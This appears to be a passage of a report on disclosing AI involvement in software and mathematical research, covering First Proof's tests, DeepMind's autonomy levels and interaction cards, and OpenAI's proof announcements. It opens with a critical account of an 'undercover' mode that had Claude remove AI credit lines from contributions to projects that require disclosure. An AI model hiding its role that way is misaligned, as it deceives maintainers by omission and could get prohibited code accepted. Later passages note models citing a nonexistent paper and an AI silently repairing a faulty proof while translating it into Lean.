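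The most serious criticism concerns maintainers who have said they want to know whether code was written by AI. The Hacker News user mikkupikku argued that many people object to AI-written code, and that deceiving them by omission would be unethical even if all their reasons were bad. A contributor who disagrees with a project's rule can still know that its maintainers are relying on it.

AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that some critics also thought the mode conflicted with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), because the certificate depends on clear authorship. This criticism is less persuasive, because contributors can sign the DCO without stating which tools they used. It would apply in QEMU, which based its ban on AI-generated code on the DCO, but such a contribution would break that ban even if the AI's role were disclosed.

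Another Hacker News user argued for silence on legal grounds, saying that people unsure of a risk shouldn't document it. Someone replied that this doesn't remove the risk. If the code turned out to contain copied work, the project would still have to replace it, which would be much harder without a record of which parts came from a model.

How much harm the mode did depends on how often staff used it on projects that required disclosure. The leaked code contains the instructions, but it doesn't record which contributions they affected, whether employees told maintainers about the AI in some other way, or whether Claude always obeyed. One Hacker News user reported having to delete credit lines with a script because Claude sometimes added them after being told not to. Outsiders can't count the affected commits by searching for Claude's credit line, since the mode removed it.

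The consequences would also have varied by project. An unlabelled contribution to Debian would break no disclosure rule. Servo's rules barred the code even if it was labelled, so hiding the AI's part could have got prohibited code accepted. To follow Ghostty's rule, an Anthropic employee would have had to add "Claude Code" to the pull request by hand. If a project's submission form included a direct question about AI and the employee let Claude fill it in, Claude could have followed its undercover instructions only by leaving the answer blank or giving a false one.

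Most disclosure rules wouldn't have forced Anthropic to reveal a secret, because a general label or a tool's name satisfies them. The exception was the Linux kernel, whose rules still called for the exact model version at the time the code leaked, so Anthropic's staff could have faced the problem Tso raised in July.

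## How First Proof and Google DeepMind record who did what

A credit line like Claude Code's shows that a model took part in the work, but not whether it supplied the main idea or tidied up someone else's. In mathematics, that difference decides who gets the credit. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, controls the conditions in which AI systems work to try to establish what they contributed. Google DeepMind grades its results and summarizes the conversations behind them. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, has labelled the passages of a paper as human or AI writing.

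### OpenAI's entry in First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that they knew the answers but had never shared the questions publicly, so a model could not have learned either in training. Anyone could spend a week on the problems with any AI system. The organizers didn't grade the results or check how much people had helped the AI systems.

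OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and published its attempts at the start of 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted six days later, describes "limited human supervision". Staff helped in four ways:

- They sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
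- They passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

This list is fairly candid, but OpenAI doesn't say which proofs received which help. A suggestion to go back to one strategy could help a lot on a problem with many dead ends, even if the model had thought of the strategy first. Choosing between attempts also takes mathematical judgement, and "a few" is too vague for readers to calculate a success rate.

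The model was also changing during the challenge, because OpenAI was still training it. James Lee, a researcher there, said it could solve problems 9 and 10 at first. As training continued, it solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI would therefore have to give a date as well as a name to identify the model behind a particular proof.

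OpenAI initially thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right too, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's commentary and other people's analysis. That left five proofs that it thought had a high chance of being correct. Any expert could look for the mistake because the proof was public, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI's staff did in the same way.

The updated submission has an appendix of example prompts, which OpenAI says "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". Because the prompts are simulated, readers can't use them to check whether someone gave a model the key step of a proof. OpenAI acknowledged that its process "was not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation.

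Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models, in First Proof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted judged that it had solved six of the ten problems, including problem 2. The experts disagreed only about problem 8. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists OpenAI's score of about five beside Aletheia's six. But OpenAI says people steered its model, Google DeepMind says Aletheia worked alone, and First Proof verified neither account.

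### The second round

For the second round the organizers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, explain that this was the only way to have "total clarity about prompts and human interaction". They set four main conditions:

- A system could use only models that any member of the public could access.
- It had 24 hours to solve ten new problems, with no human input after the start.
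- It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)
- First Proof could publish all the output, logs and code.

The first condition ruled out internal models like the one OpenAI had used in February. The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academics. The organizers ran each harness on a fresh rented machine. They then gave the proofs animal names and sent them to 30 expert referees, who didn't know which system had written each one. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

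| System | Main model | Proofs passed, out of ten | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimate) |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The harnesses look less impressive once their cost is considered. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on the winning harness, compares it with plain ChatGPT on nine problems. The harness solved six and ChatGPT four, but the harness cost about $350 a problem and ChatGPT about $12.

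The comparison leaves out problem 6, on which ProofCouncil produced nothing because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors. ChatGPT's answer to that problem came from a separate retry. The organizers disclosed this difference in treatment.

First Proof was less strict in a separate community experiment, planned to begin on 17 June with fewer problems. It requested but did not require a complete transcript of participants' exchanges with the models, including all human involvement, and a record of the tokens used or their cost. The organizers said they would not formally verify whether the systems had worked alone. They planned a third graded round for August to October, with much the same process as the second.

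Even the second round's logs probably leave out GPT-5.5 Pro's raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. That reasoning might have settled a question about credit on the first problem. Referees complained that two of the proofs resembled the work of a mathematician called Turetsky without citing it, but they could only write that the omission was serious "if the AI system was aware of" that work.

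The borrowing was more obvious on problem 2, where three systems adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, even copying the labels in his diagrams, but did not cite it. Referees recognized that the argument was largely Schwartz's because they knew his work. Full disclosure of who ran the system, and how, would not have revealed this.

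A later paper, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten of the same problems. But a model checked nine of those passes, and the tenth was a partial result. First Proof had also released the problems and answers on the same day, so the answers were already online when anyone tried the problems outside the official test. Ansatz's ten passes therefore can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six.

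### DeepMind's levels

First Proof can be this strict because it sets the problems and runs the models. A lab announcing its own result needs another way to describe what people did. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's main paper on Aletheia, proposes two scales inspired by the standard levels for self-driving cars.

The first scale measures autonomy. At level H, people produced the core mathematics and the AI's contribution was minor. At level C, both made essential contributions. At level A, the AI generated all of the core mathematics without essential human help, though people may have written the paper.

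The second scale measures how significant the result is, regardless of who found it.

| Level | Standard | DeepMind's results at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for a student exercise or competition | Four problems posed by Paul Erdős (A0) |
| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper | A fifth Erdős problem (A1) |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable journal | Five papers (one A2, two C2, two H2) |
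| 3 | Worthy of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark for a generation | None |

The A2 paper illustrates the grading. It calculates "eigenweights", constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Someone asked Aletheia to find them for one family of mathematical groups, type A, and then for types C and D. Each time, Aletheia returned a fully correct solution using methods from a different field. People chose the questions and wrote the paper but, according to Feng and colleagues, added nothing to the mathematics, so the autonomy level is A. The result was new, and the team considered it good enough for a journal but not a major advance, so the significance level is 2.

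DeepMind has published the prompts and outputs, so an expert can check whether the prompts contain hints and whether the answers are correct. But readers have to take DeepMind's word that there were no other relevant conversations, and rely on its judgement of significance. Tony Feng, who wrote the eigenweights paper, is a leader of the Aletheia project, so he helped to grade his own work. The paper had been submitted to a journal but not yet accepted.

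Level A also doesn't count choosing the question as a human contribution. The team asked Aletheia for the general answer because an earlier Gemini model had found some eigenweights in a special case. First Proof's organizers argue that finding interesting conjectures is at least as important as proving them. On that view, a person can contribute a good deal to a result classified as "essentially autonomous".

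The line between H and C can be harder to draw. One H2 paper, on the speed of certain algorithms for making decisions under uncertainty, uses a bound that Aletheia found. Feng and colleagues justify the H partly by saying that the human authors could have supplied the AI's parts themselves. But they also report that Aletheia's bound was the best known, and significantly better than the one from Carlo Pagano and other mathematicians. The human bound was enough for the paper's main purpose, which makes H defensible, but readers can't test whether the authors could have supplied the AI's parts.

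The levels also don't record failures, which DeepMind reported separately for the Erdős problems. Aletheia tried 700 problems and returned 212 possible solutions, of which the team could grade 200 definitively. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Most of the 13 repeated or pointed to work already in the literature. The paper counts four autonomous solutions but names five, including one that it elsewhere classes as a rediscovery.

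DeepMind searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to rule out copying in the rediscoveries. Outsiders have only DeepMind's report of that search, and they couldn't have done the same for GPT-5.5 Pro in First Proof. Feng and colleagues warn that a model may still reproduce something from its training without attribution, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

### Interaction cards

DeepMind's second proposal is a "Human-AI Interaction Card", a short table that lists, in order, what a person asked and what the AI returned. The card for the eigenweights paper has six entries, three questions and three solutions, and ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for a C2 paper about independent sets (groups of points in a network with no direct links between them) gives a better idea of a collaboration:

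1. A person asked for a proof of an inequality.
2. Gemini 3 Deep Think returned a correct one.
3. A person asked about a harder extension.
4. Aletheia returned an outline with the crucial ideas.
5. People worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

The AI supplied the strategy and the people filled in the steps, which is unusual, and a single letter C would not show that. The card takes seconds to read, and a sceptic can compare it with the raw record.

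The comparison is worth making because the cards can be wrong or incomplete. In the main text of the same paper, Feng and colleagues write that the mathematicians first proved the inequality with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, not Gemini 3, the model named on the card. The mathematicians may have run the question again on the newer model, or one of the names may be a mistake. Feng and colleagues also made a tidy card for the other C2 paper, although elsewhere they describe the interaction as "too messy to replicate exactly".

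The cards also don't fully identify the model. "Aletheia" is a harness in which one part generates a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises. The paper describes the underlying Gemini model only as somewhere between the July 2025 and January 2026 versions. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that two of the outputs in DeepMind's Aletheia collection did not come from Aletheia, though DeepMind's guide to the files identifies them.

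Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs for papers at levels C and A. This is a sensible minimum, but each paper's authors decide which ones are important. A prompt that looks routine to them might contain a hint that an outside expert would notice.

### The December 2026 papers

DeepMind's latest number theory results are a much bigger test of its approach to disclosure. In early December it posted two papers, totaling 261 pages, in the same public GitHub collection as Aletheia's prompts. The longer one proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984 about the statistics of certain number systems.

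DeepMind named the model as an internal version of Gemini 4. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that two multi-agent harnesses, Cogentic and Aletheia2, ran on the model and that Pagano was the only human collaborator. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, and the translations passed the checker. But Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not yet released the Lean code, so other mathematicians could not rerun the check or see exactly which statements it covered.

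It isn't clear from the early press coverage whether the papers include autonomy levels, interaction cards or prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that Cogentic generated the arguments, which suggests level A. If Pagano's guidance included an essential idea, the level would be C. A card with the raw prompts would help to decide between the two levels, but the Lean code wouldn't.

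### Schmitt's labels

Schmitt, whom DeepMind consulted while developing its scheme, had already used a more detailed one in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025), which marks human writing in blue and AI writing in brown. The paper concerns a geometric quantity that depends on a list of whole numbers with a fixed sum. Schmitt conjectured that the quantity is largest when the numbers are as equal as possible, and several OpenAI models proved this without human help. He left GPT-5's proof almost unchanged so that readers could judge the quality of the model's work.

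The labels show even small human corrections. GPT-5 gave a wrong formula for the simplest case in a side remark, and a note in the paper quotes the error and says Schmitt corrected it. An appendix also reports that some models gave false counterexamples and at least one cited a paper that doesn't exist.

Schmitt also linked to many of his conversations with the models, including the prompts. These conversations cover drafting the paper, finding references, proving the smallest value and designing the labels. The links don't include the GPT-5 run that produced the main proof. Schmitt calls them examples, so they may leave out other conversations too.

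He reported that producing a Lean version of part of the argument took about a day, although he had never used Lean and didn't edit any of the code himself. His AI subscriptions cost $140 a month. He didn't say how long the labelling took, but it was probably much quicker than the Lean work, at least once Claude had helped him write the typesetting commands, which he has published for others to use. Remembering where each paragraph came from throughout a project is harder than adding the labels.

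That becomes difficult when people and models keep rewriting each other's text. For *Conference signals* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a section from handwritten notes, and one of the human authors then rewrote it, replacing about 90% of the words by ChatGPT's estimate. A single blue (human) or brown (AI) label on that section would leave out one of those contributions. The paper instead lists what ChatGPT did by theorem, figure and section, including one theorem that ChatGPT found and several others for which it produced first proofs.

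A list like that would be easier to adopt widely and would tell most mathematicians what they want to know, since they care more about who found a theorem than who wrote a paragraph. The need is large. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, found 717 records of work on named open problems. Its table of the oldest problems solved gives the model as "not specified" for one first posed in 1974. Schmitt's labels would suit papers in which the wording is evidence, as it was in his. They would add little to most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, because nearly every paragraph would presumably be labelled brown.

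### What a reader can check

| Method | What a reader can check | What rests on the authors' word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first-round report | The proofs | Human hints, number of attempts, which version of the model found which proof |
| First Proof's second-round test | The proofs, code, prompts, logs, costs and referees' reports | Very little, if the reader trusts the organizers |
| DeepMind's levels | The significance, if the reader is an expert | That nobody supplied an essential idea |
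| DeepMind's cards | The summary, against the published prompts and outputs | That no important exchange is missing, and which model ran |
| Schmitt's labels | Some passages, against the linked conversations | The remaining labels, and who reworked what |

Of these methods, only the second-round test can largely rule out hidden human help. It also produced most of the process records that AGMAI later asked labs to publish. But it excludes internal models, which labs now use for many of their most important results. A lab could let First Proof's organizers test an internal model on new problems under the same rules, without releasing it to anyone else. The organizers would still have to trust the lab to run the model honestly on its own servers, as they already trust OpenAI when they test ChatGPT.

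## OpenAI's mathematical results from unreleased models, to September 2026

First Proof's second round excluded internal models, so it could not test the systems behind OpenAI's best-known mathematics. Readers depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish about those results. The company became much more open about how its models had worked between October 2025 and September 2026, but it didn't name the model in two of the four announcements covered here.

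### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved, and had made progress on another eleven. OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder reported that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom marks a problem "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed.

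Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted their mistake. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

Weil named GPT-5 but didn't specify whether it had worked out the solutions or located them in the existing literature. "Found" can mean either, and a few more words would have made clear which he meant. The literature search was still worth announcing, since the mathematician Terence Tao considers such searches one of the most immediately useful things AI can do for mathematics. Bloom could correct the claim quickly because the problems were on a public list that he maintained.

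### The unit distance proof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's most famous conjectures. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only very slightly faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs is at least n raised to some fixed power greater than 1. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that the power can be 1.014.

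This time outside mathematicians checked the proof before OpenAI announced it. They also wrote a companion paper explaining the argument. Bloom, who contributed to the paper, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem.

OpenAI described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model that was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. It didn't name the model, so readers couldn't connect the proof to later models. OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning but left the prompt out of the announcement. According to a comment on a blog post about the result, the technical paper says that an AI generated the prompt.

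After verifying the proof, OpenAI also took the unusual step of running its models on the same problem with varying amounts of computing power and reporting how often they solved it. This helps readers judge whether the original proof was a fluke. But OpenAI had originally tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and the announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of failures. Those figures would be more useful to someone choosing a new problem for the model than the success rate on a problem it had already solved.

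### Whom to name as the author

The technical paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed this a week later in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. His co-blogger had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that it was wrong to single out the people involved at the end, because the whole company had achieved the result.

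Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about this paper. He compared it to the paper that confirmed the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. That paper's author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration", but it lists nearly three thousand people at the end. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI formally published its proof, it should also list everyone who had worked on the model and name at least one person to handle legal matters.

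Most publishers that refuse AI authors follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which reasons that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. A company can do all three, so OpenAI's author line seems compatible with COPE's reasoning, but it gives readers much less information than the physicists' list does.

Fortnow thinks a model becomes a tool once the company releases it. A researcher who then solves a problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but needn't make the company a co-author. This is a slightly odd rule about credit, because the model's contribution to a proof is the same before and after release. It works better as a rule about responsibility, because before release only the company can run the model and explain what it did.

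Fortnow also imagined a researcher who writes a paper by email with a student, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its replies. He would remove the student from the author list, but would find it strange to publish the paper under the researcher's name alone.

When OpenAI released ten more results in August, it accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness and said that a human byline on a wholly AI-generated proof would be a misrepresentation. This is a good argument against a false byline, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should leave out its staff's names. OpenAI says that people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. A paper could credit the model with the mathematics and still list who did those jobs, which would also give mathematicians somebody to write to with questions.

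### Ten results from Astra

OpenAI credited the August results to an internal version of Astra and released a Lean proof of each one. It also published what it called "a model's narration of its thinking process". Willison explained that a model had written these narrations, using reasoning records that OpenAI kept private to reconstruct how each proof came together. A narration is probably easier to follow than the raw reasoning, but if no failed approach or borrowed idea appears in it, readers can't tell whether there was none or whether the model left it out.

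The cost of about $2,000 measures how much text the model produced, and OpenAI may have spent considerably more or less. OpenAI counted the tokens "needed to find solutions", which seems to exclude the writing-up and the Lean work, and may exclude unsuccessful attempts. It priced those tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, presumably because Astra had no public price yet.

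Willison called the release "a decent level of transparency", but wanted to see the prompts and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't given the number of failures. Both omissions make it harder to judge how impressive the results are. OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments, but a prompt that suggested a particular method would weaken that claim. And a model that solves ten problems out of twelve is much more useful than one that solves ten out of a thousand. Competition doesn't seem to require labs to keep their prompts secret, since Anthropic had released some of its own a few days earlier with a set of results in cryptography.

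### The Navier–Stokes release

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up" under the Navier–Stokes equations, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" but does not name it.

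The announcement describes the process in much more detail than the earlier ones:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems.
2. It gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can blow up.
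3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.
4. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. It used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group, and used them in new prompts.
6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents completed the proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

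The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together.

The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit complained in *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post written the next day, that such announcements came with "no information at all about how the result was achieved". This announcement does give some information, but it leaves out the prompts and the agents' messages and doesn't list the "few other" problems that OpenAI tried. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so even the model's name would not fully identify what produced the proof.

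OpenAI's executives described the cost as "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The highest published estimate, $22.5 million from Mint, is the price of all 300 billion tokens at Astra's rates. At those rates, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost just under $10 million. OpenAI told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science. On any of these estimates, few mathematicians could afford to repeat the work even if OpenAI released the model.

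OpenAI was less clear about what people had done. In a private message quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck wrote that the model had found the proof "with very little human input". People did select the easier problems, decide when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and arrange for the groups to share ideas. They may have contributed little to the mathematics, since Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both "autonomous" and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. An interaction card like Google DeepMind's would have shown whether any of that direction included mathematical ideas.

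*Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* again lists "OpenAI" as its author, and its table of contents covers only the mathematics. The version OpenAI released on 8 September lacked some important references. Two days later the European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, and identified their work as references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper. In the first version, those numbers refer to other people's work and none of the three appears in the list, so OpenAI seems to have added their work afterwards. The society also reported that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

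That month, 25 leading mathematicians complained in an open letter, quoted by Mint, that labs often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly or citing earlier work.

### What the model had been exposed to

The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They had used Claude and Codex, and Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI contacted them on 6 September, after it had finished its own proof.

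The two sides disagree about the conversations that followed. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be left off as an author, and that Bubeck threatened him by asking why he would ruin his career. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he took it back immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the team had acted with integrity, and had offered to let the pair announce first and to suggest that they receive the prize. TNW did not independently verify either account.

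Mathematicians can study the proof without knowing who is right about those calls, but to assign credit they need to know whether the pair's unpublished work influenced the model. The work could have done so in at least three ways.

- **Direct access.** OpenAI's staff or agents could have read the drafts. OpenAI says that neither saw any of the pair's work before its release. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live access to the web.
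- **Training.** The model could have learned from the drafts. OpenAI thought this unlikely, but wrote that it "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models.
- **The rumour itself.** OpenAI admits that this was why it started. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem makes it more attractive to try, even if the rumour doesn't include the method.

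Buckmaster says the pair made their main breakthrough on 15 August, and OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August. These dates don't establish whether OpenAI trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had, and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI also argues that the proofs differ significantly. Even the Euler results are different, since the pair's version has an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't. This is good evidence that the model didn't copy a proof, but weaker evidence that it wasn't given a hint about strategy, because a hint about which version of a problem to attack might leave no trace in the finished proof. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a smooth outside force, a route that he and Alpöge had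 quietly chosen and he thought almost nobody else was trying. OpenAI's explanation is that it assigned every version of the problem to some group of agents. The prompts could confirm this. OpenAI offered to show them to the pair but did not include them in its announcement.

TNW suggested that the dispute could be settled by finding out which OpenAI products and plans the pair had used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs could show what the agents read during those 88 hours. An investigator would also need OpenAI's training records to find out what the model had learned earlier. None of the disclosure formats proposed for research papers would cover those records in enough detail. Axios pointed out that the answer matters to any researcher who uses a lab's tools for unpublished work.

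### What Buckmaster and Alpöge disclosed

The pair's disclosures were uneven. Buckmaster named the OpenAI models they had used, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and said Astra had only helped to write up and check their arguments. But he called Anthropic's model just "Claude". Bubeck says the pair admitted to using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof. If so, they also did not tell readers which unreleased model they had used. Buckmaster was much more open about the writing, calling the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologizing for it. He said outside pressure had forced them to publish early.

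On 20 November the pair released a 79-page paper proving that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. The pair also released a proof with Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations without an outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, credits the mathematicians by name and says they worked with "heavy AI assistance" on Euler and "heavy AI usage" on Navier–Stokes. Those phrases indicate how much the pair relied on AI, but not which models they used or for what.

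Alpöge gave a better account of another result that day, making clear who had contributed what and which parts of his explanation to distrust. The result was his proof, with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he wrote that he had chosen the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He also warned that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might be nonsense.

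### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that its Navier–Stokes theorem is true, but not that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct, because the Lean proof differs from that argument in places. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed these differences in October.

The problem comes from how an AI turns a written proof into Lean. It starts with a correct Lean statement of the theorem, then uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The checker doesn't compare the Lean proof with the written one, so the AI can repair a mistake or switch to a different argument without anyone noticing.

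Bastounis and colleagues first demonstrated this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct one and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

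OpenAI's work has two documented mismatches between the paper and the Lean version. In one, the paper bounds the size of a certain solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The Lean version requires m + 5, so its result is weaker. The other is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between two flows, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference changes from place to place. The Lean proof reaches its bound by a substantially different method.

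Neither mismatch shows the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim it is. The weaker estimates are presumably enough to prove the theorem, since Lean accepts the whole proof. Anders Hansen told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

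That is plausible, because one model found the proof and another, Astra, wrote the Lean version. But OpenAI has the records and could presumably find out. It could also have looked for mismatches before publishing. Astra described the difference in less than four minutes when Bastounis and colleagues pointed it to each of the two passages.

A formal check can replace details about how a proof was produced if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But mathematicians also want to learn from the written argument, and here they can't assume that Lean has checked the steps they are reading. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave Astra, which would at least show whether it asked for a faithful translation of the written argument or for any proof that worked.

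The mismatch also complicates the credit dispute. Someone looking for traces of Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas would have to examine both of OpenAI's arguments, and the Lean checker can't detect a borrowed idea in either.

### The four announcements compared

| | Weil's post, October 2025 | Unit distance, May 2026 | Ten results, August 2026 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | Unnamed internal model | An internal version of Astra | Unnamed internal model, "significantly more capable" than Astra |
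| Prompts | None | None in the announcement | None | Described in general terms; offered privately to Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| Reasoning | None | Abridged version | Narrations written by a model | None |
| Compute | None | Success rates at different amounts of computing power | Tokens worth about $2,000 at Sol's prices | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours and 130 billion tokens |
| Failed attempts | None | Repeated runs on this problem only | None | Other Millennium problems mentioned; no full list |
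| Human work | None | Outside mathematicians checked and explained the proof | Staff helped with the manuscripts and Lean proofs | Staff chose problems, moved agents and arranged the sharing of ideas |
| Authorship | GPT-5 credited with solutions it had only located | "OpenAI" | OpenAI rejected human authorship of the proofs | "OpenAI" |

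## Mathematicians' release standards and OpenAI's October 2026 releases

When a lab posts a proof on its own website, nobody can reject it for lacking a disclosure statement, as a conference can with a paper. Mathematicians tried twice in 2026 to set out what they expect of AI-assisted results. The Leiden Declaration, from June, is mostly about how mathematicians should use AI, while AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September are for the labs. A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

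### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists discussed the mechanization of mathematics. Jim Portegies then convened a working group of 16, including Johannes Schmitt, which spent eight months writing the declaration. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

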